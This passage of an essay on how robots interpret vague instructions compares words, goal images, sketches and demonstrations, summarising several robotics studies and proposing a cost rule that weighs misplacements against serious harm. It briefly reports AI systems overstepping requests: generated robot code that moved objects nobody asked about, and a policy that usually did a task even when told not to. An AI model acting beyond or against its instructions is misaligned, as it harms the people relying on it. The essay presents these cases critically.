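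The main reply is that vague words can carry more information than precise ones. *Explaining vague language* credits this result to Égré, Spector, Mortier and Verheyen, who treat the listener as updating probabilities. To see how this might work with the cup and bowl, suppose the robot thinks "near" could reach 10, 20 or 30 cm, with equal probability, and has no other reason to prefer any distance. A spot within 10 cm counts as near on all three readings, one between 10 and 20 cm on two, and one between 20 and 30 cm on only one. The three bands therefore get probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

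"Within 30 cm" would have given each band 0.33, and "within 10 cm" would have ruled out two of them. If the owner prefers the cup close but would accept it further away, "near" conveys this better than either exact phrase.

*Explaining vague language* argues that the two results do not contradict each other. In the example, the owner may use "near" with perfect consistency, but the robot doesn't know where her boundary is. Lipman's argument concerns a speaker who is herself inconsistent.

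A robot will often be in this position, because people differ. Franke argues that vagueness across a population is natural when speakers have learned words in different ways and perceive things differently. A language model that learned "tidy" from millions of people has learned something like an average of their standards, and the owner's standard may be some way from it. People's standards can differ widely, as when the annotators agreed only 67% of the time about messy desks.

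Vague words can also help with searching, as the computer scientist Kees van Deemter has argued. A helper who has to fetch "the thick folder" can start with the thickest and work down. If he is asked for "the folder over 3 cm thick", he has no order to search in, and he may reject the right folder if the owner misjudged its thickness.

A vague word often causes a robot little trouble. Told to put a cup near a bowl, it can put the cup 5 cm away, which nearly everyone would call near. Vagueness causes more trouble when the table is too crowded to leave a spot that is clearly near, or when the exact position matters and the speaker has no easy way to say it.

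A general instruction even has an advantage over a picture, because it lets the robot use information the owner didn't have. If the drawer turns out to be full, a robot told to "tidy up" can use the tray instead, but that result wouldn't match a goal photograph showing the tray empty.

### Words and pictures on the same robot

*RT-Sketch* compares three policies trained on the same set of about 80,000 recorded robot demonstrations. The first, RT-1, takes an instruction. The second has nearly the same design but takes a goal image, and the third takes a line drawing of the desired scene.

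The researchers tested each policy on six skills, with 15 scenes per skill. They measured how far, in pixels, the objects ended up from their places in a reference photograph. They also counted the runs in which the robot retried excessively, grasping and replacing objects to get a better match. This sometimes undid its progress or knocked things off the table.

| Test | Error: language | Error: goal image | Error: sketch | Retried: language | Retried: goal image | Retried: sketch |
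|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.89 | 3.49 | 0% | 33% | 6% |
| Place an object upright | 7.84 | 4.18 | 5.08 | 6% | 27% | 0% |
| Close a drawer | 2.69 | 3.71 | 3.02 | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Average of all six skills | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 1% | 22% | 5% |
| Extra objects on the table | not tested | 7.95 | 4.78 | not tested | 67% | 13% |
| Ambiguous or unfamiliar instructions | 8.03 | not tested | 4.45 | 40% | not tested | 13% |

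On the six ordinary skills, the goal-image policy was about one pixel more accurate on average, though the language policy did better at opening and closing drawers. The largest gap was in placing objects upright, but the measure is misleading for that skill. The image policy tended to put cans and bottles in the right spot without standing them up, while the language policy stood them up in a different spot.

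Anyone who had asked for the can to be upright would have been happier with the language policy. The instruction did not say where to put the can, but the error measure includes the policy's choice of place as a mistake. Some of the measured disadvantage of language therefore comes from generality that a speaker might not mind.

The goal image also had a drawback. When the researchers added five to nine irrelevant objects to the scenes for moving one object near another, the image policy's error doubled, and it retried excessively in 67% of runs. It often kept picking up and putting down the wrong object. In one of these scenes, any of several pieces of fruit would have served, but the goal image committed the robot to a particular one. Real desks have many irrelevant objects, and a robot that keeps regrasping them is more likely to knock a cup over onto the receipts.

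The last row of the table looks like the price of ambiguity, since the language policy's error was nearly twice that of the sketch policy. But the 15 instructions behind it were of three kinds:

- Some really were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" with more than one orange in view.
- Others were clear to a person but used wording that RT-1 had not learned, such as "move left apple near orange".
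- The rest were more abstract, such as "complete the rainbow".

The result therefore reflects both the ambiguity of the words and the model's limited ability to interpret instructions. When the researchers asked RT-1 to move a bag of crisps to the left, it tried to open a drawer. They also didn't run the image policy in this test, so the figures don't show that a photograph would have worked better than words.

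RT-1 is also a poor stand-in for the listener in the desk example. It learned to turn instructions into movements and has no model of why a speaker says something. With two oranges on the table, a person might check which one the speaker had been peeling. RT-1 often tried to pick up any object the instruction mentioned and did nothing more. The 8.03 pixels show how ambiguous words affected one policy of this kind, and a robot that could interpret them might do much better.

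### The effort of being exact

People can make an instruction more exact by adding words, but this takes effort. Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) measured that effort in *ImageInThat*. Their system shows the user a picture of her kitchen in which she can drag objects to new places and click cupboards open or shut. Each change becomes a step on a timeline, so she creates a series of edited goal images without doing the task herself.

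Ten people used this system and a typed version of it to give instructions for four jobs: storing groceries, sorting fruit, cooking a stir-fry and washing dishes.

| Average per task | Dragging objects in images | Typing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 110.8 seconds | 363.9 seconds |
| All errors | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that a robot would understand (out of 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

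People took less than a third as long with images as with typed instructions and left out fewer steps, though the difference in total errors was not statistically significant. Typing was slowest when they had to single out one of several similar objects or describe an exact position. While typing, they also had to keep track of where everything would be after each step, which one participant compared to "playing a game of blindfolded chess".

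These figures probably overstate the disadvantage of language. The typed instructions had to cover every step and could deal with only one object at a time. Mahadevan and colleagues say the study shows the best case for images and the worst case for text, because a language model could break "wash the dishes" into steps itself. The participants were in effect writing for a listener who infers nothing. They could have left out most of what they typed if the listener could fill in the gaps, and people speak loosely to save that effort.

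No robot carried out the instructions in this comparison. In a separate test, the researchers had GPT-4o turn edited images into robot code. It succeeded in all 20 attempts at two simple tasks, but in only 8 of 10 attempts at one harder task and 7 of 10 at another.

Some of the code did things nobody had asked for. In one task, the user wanted to wash an orange, and in six attempts the code also moved a second orange into another bowl. In another task, three attempts included instructions to rearrange the spoons. GPT-4o had apparently detected changes between the pictures that weren't there. A series of pictures can therefore also lead a robot to do more than the user wanted, if it misidentifies which changes the user made.

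### Watching what the speaker does

Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" rarely has to explain which door, because the listener can see where she is going. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built CLIPS, an assistant that reasons this way.

CLIPS assumes that the person has worked out a plan for both of them and has mentioned only a few steps of it. It considers every possible goal and asks how well each would explain what she has done and said. Leaving out terms for how the environment changes and when she decides to speak, the calculation is:

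$$P(g,\pi \mid a,u) \propto P(g)\,P(\pi \mid g)\prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t,\pi)\,P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)$$

- $g$ is a possible goal, and $\pi$ is a joint plan for reaching it.
- $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$.
- $a_t$ is the person's action at that step, and $u_t$ is what she says, if anything.
- $P(u_t \mid s_t,\pi)$ is the probability that someone with this plan would say this. A language model estimates how likely each possible command is to come out in these words.

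The formula leaves out the assistant's own actions. If CLIPS counted its own inaction as evidence, it might infer that the person had a goal she needed no help with.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given how likely each goal is. This helps even when the person's goal remains uncertain. In one puzzle, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door when there are two. One of them leads to both of the gems she might want, so CLIPS opens that one.

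The table shows the average probability that CLIPS assigned to the person's true goal, in puzzles with keys and doors and in a simulated household.

| Evidence | Puzzles | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human judges assigned the true goal a probability of 0.67 in the puzzles, and their answers closely matched those of CLIPS. Neither the words nor the actions were enough alone. In one household task, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many she needs, but the listener can infer it from the plates.

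Watching also has drawbacks. If an owner says "tidy up" and leaves for work, the robot has no actions to watch, so CLIPS must infer her goal from her words alone. CLIPS also has to list every possible goal in advance, which was feasible with four gems or a dozen household tasks but would not be in a real home.

In one puzzle, the person asks for a single red key although she needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. That is welcome in a game, but a robot that regularly did more than its owner asked might start to overreach. CLIPS also minimises mostly time and effort, so it would protect the receipts only if someone had included their loss in what it minimises.

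Even people can't always tell from context what a speaker meant. *HandMeThat* sorts its instructions into four levels of difficulty, and people attempted 25 tasks at each level. They knew where everything was and had one attempt at each task.

| Level | What the robot needs to understand the request | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The words alone | 92% |
| 2 | The words and the person's goal | 80% |
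| 3 | Also, why she chose these words | 36% |
| 4 | More information than the situation contains | 16% |

The fall at level 3 is partly due to the Rational Speech Acts model that the researchers used to produce the instructions. The model's speaker assumes the listener has already worked out her goal, so she leaves out more than he can recover. This is an artefact of the benchmark, but people make the same mistake when they forget how little a helper knows about their plans. At level 4, the only good response is to find out more. The benchmark allows the robot to ask questions, but the researchers turned this option off for the human participants because none of the learned systems could use it.

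### Asking which one

In *Robotic Task Ambiguity Resolution via Natural Language Interaction*, Chisari, von Hartz and colleagues (2025) gave a robot the ability to ask about ambiguous instructions. Their system, AmbResVLM, uses a vision-language model to compare an instruction with a camera image. It lists the objects the task needs and decides whether the instruction could refer to more than one of them. If so, it asks the user, interprets the answer and marks the right object in the image.

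On a real robot arm, the average success rate rose from 69.6% to 97.1%. The researchers tested three tasks, such as putting a cup on a tray, in four kinds of scene, with 20 attempts at each combination.

| Scenes | Earlier system | With AmbResVLM |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants the object from the training demonstrations (nine combinations) | 89.4% | 97.2% |
| The user wants another object of the same type (three combinations) | 10.0% | 96.7% |

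The earlier system recognised objects by how they looked in the training demonstrations. If it had learned with a blue cup, the user couldn't tell it that she now wanted the yellow one. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the user's words affect the choice of object at all. The experiment doesn't compare a robot that asks with one that guesses well from the same words.

Chisari and colleagues also tested how well the system decides when to ask for clarification. On pictures of an office and a kitchen, it flagged 78% of the ambiguous instructions, but only 48% of the instructions it flagged were ambiguous. They describe their dataset as balanced between clear and ambiguous instructions. If the half they used for testing is balanced too, the system must have flagged about 85% of the clear ones, so it was slightly more likely to question a clear instruction than an ambiguous one. It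 would then question about four in five instructions overall, which is safe but tiresome, and owners who got used to needless questions might stop reading them carefully.

The user's answer does not always solve the problem either. In the office and kitchen pictures, the system identified the right objects in 75% of cases after the reply.

AmbResVLM's questions also address only one kind of underspecification, which is when an instruction could refer to any of several similar objects. It could ask which pile the owner means, but it would have no reason to ask whether she wants to keep the receipts, because nothing in "tidy up" refers to them. A robot has to recognize that the receipts might matter before it can ask about them, and recognizing this already requires much of the pragmatic inference.

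### Saying it and showing it

The owner can use both words and pictures. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) tested DeL-TaCo, a system that takes a demonstration and an instruction together. It receives each demonstration as only two or four still pictures, which provide little more information than a series of goal images would.

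They designed 300 simulated tasks in which the demonstration and the instruction are each ambiguous alone. For example, a demonstration might show the robot putting a cup in a red container at the front left. If the containers have since moved, the robot can't tell whether to choose the red one, the one at the front or the one on the left. The instruction specifies which container to use, while the demonstration shows what an unfamiliar word such as "trapezoidal" refers to.

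| Success on new tasks | Objects, colours and shapes all new | Only colours and shapes new |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 17.1% | 25.4% |
| Demonstration only | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Both | 25.8% | 31.6% |

Combining an instruction with a demonstration worked best in both tests. Whether the instruction alone or the demonstration alone came second depended on whether the robot already knew the objects. Yu and Mooney had to train the demonstration-only version on another 50 demonstrations of each new task to match the combined system.

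The absolute success rates are poor. Each scene had three objects and two containers, so a robot that handled objects perfectly but chose at random would succeed in one task in six (17%). Every instruction also followed one template, "put this in that", and left no social norms to infer.

On the desk, the same combination would be a photograph of the tidy surface with a note saying "the receipts go in the folder". The photograph shows where the car goes, which is tedious to describe, and the note covers what the camera can't see. The owner has to supply both, and she still has to remember to mention the receipts. If she wrote only "tidy up" under the photograph, the robot would have to infer the rest, but it would at least know she wanted the desk tidied and not cleared for sale.

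### A break-even rule

Misplacing a lamp and shredding a year's receipts are both mistakes, but they differ so much in cost that an average success rate says little about which form of instruction is better. It helps to count them separately. The expected loss from a task is roughly:

$$\text{loss} = e\,h + p\,H$$

An instruction is then the better choice when the harm it avoids exceeds the placement loss it adds:

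$$(p_{\text{image}} - p_{\text{language}})\,H > (e_{\text{language}} - e_{\text{image}})\,h$$

- $e_{\text{language}}$ and $e_{\text{image}}$ are the average numbers of misplaced objects per task when the robot receives an instruction or a goal image.
- $h$ is the cost of one misplaced object.
- $p_{\text{language}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the chances, per task, that the robot does serious harm, such as destroying the receipts.
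- $H$ is the cost of that harm, in the same units as $h$.

Suppose the instruction leads to one extra misplaced object in every four tasks, and losing the receipts is 50 times as bad as misplacing an object. The extra misplacements are then as bad as losing the receipts in 0.25/50 = 0.005 of tasks, so the instruction is worth using if it prevents that loss more often than once in 200 tasks.

The next table changes the stakes. All of its numbers are illustrative.

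| Situation | Placement gap | $h$ | $H$ | Reduction in the chance of harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk with receipts | 0.25 | 1 | 50 | 0.005 |
| Desk with papers that are easy to replace | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.125 |
| Machine part that a bad placement ruins, with something fragile nearby | 0.25 | 20 | 50 | 0.10 |
| The same part with nothing else at stake | 0.25 | 20 | 0 | No reduction is enough |

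For the desk, an instruction is better than a goal image because a slightly misplaced lamp hardly matters and the owner can move it back. But the rule favours language only if an instruction makes the robot less likely to do harm. With a policy like π0.5, which usually did a task even when researchers told it not to, the owner's words might not change what happens to the receipts.

Ambiguity can increase the chance of serious harm as well as the number of misplaced objects. "Throw away that pile" is dangerous if there are two piles and one is the receipts. The left side of the rule may then be negative, and a goal image with the correct pile missing would be safer. The advantage of words also shrinks if an engineer has a language model check every plan made from a goal image, because this lowers $p_{\text{image}}$.

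In the same units, a question that lowers the chance of losing the receipts by 0.005 reduces the expected loss by 0.25, so it is worth asking if it bothers the owner less than a quarter as much as a misplaced object. A quick "Keep these?" may meet this standard, but asking about every item on the desk probably won't. Likewise, if adding a photograph to the instruction removed the whole placement gap, it would be worth taking if the trouble came to less than 0.25. An owner who already has a suitable photograph might as well send it.

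Researchers can measure the placement errors caused by vague language much more easily than the harm its implicatures prevent. Even if a robot caused no serious harm in 600 tasks, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of serious harm was below 0.005 per task. *RT-Sketch* had 15 scenes for each skill, which is enough to detect large differences in placement but far too few to measure harms this rare.

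The last row of the table applies to a robot that presses bearings into housings at a workbench. A bearing that is half a millimetre off is scrap, the bench is otherwise empty, and the robot doesn't need to guess what people would mind. A goal image is better than "put the bearing in", and exact coordinates would probably be better still. This holds only while the bench stays empty. If a worker puts her phone down next to the housing, the phone is another difference between the bench and the photograph, and a distance planner may try to remove it.
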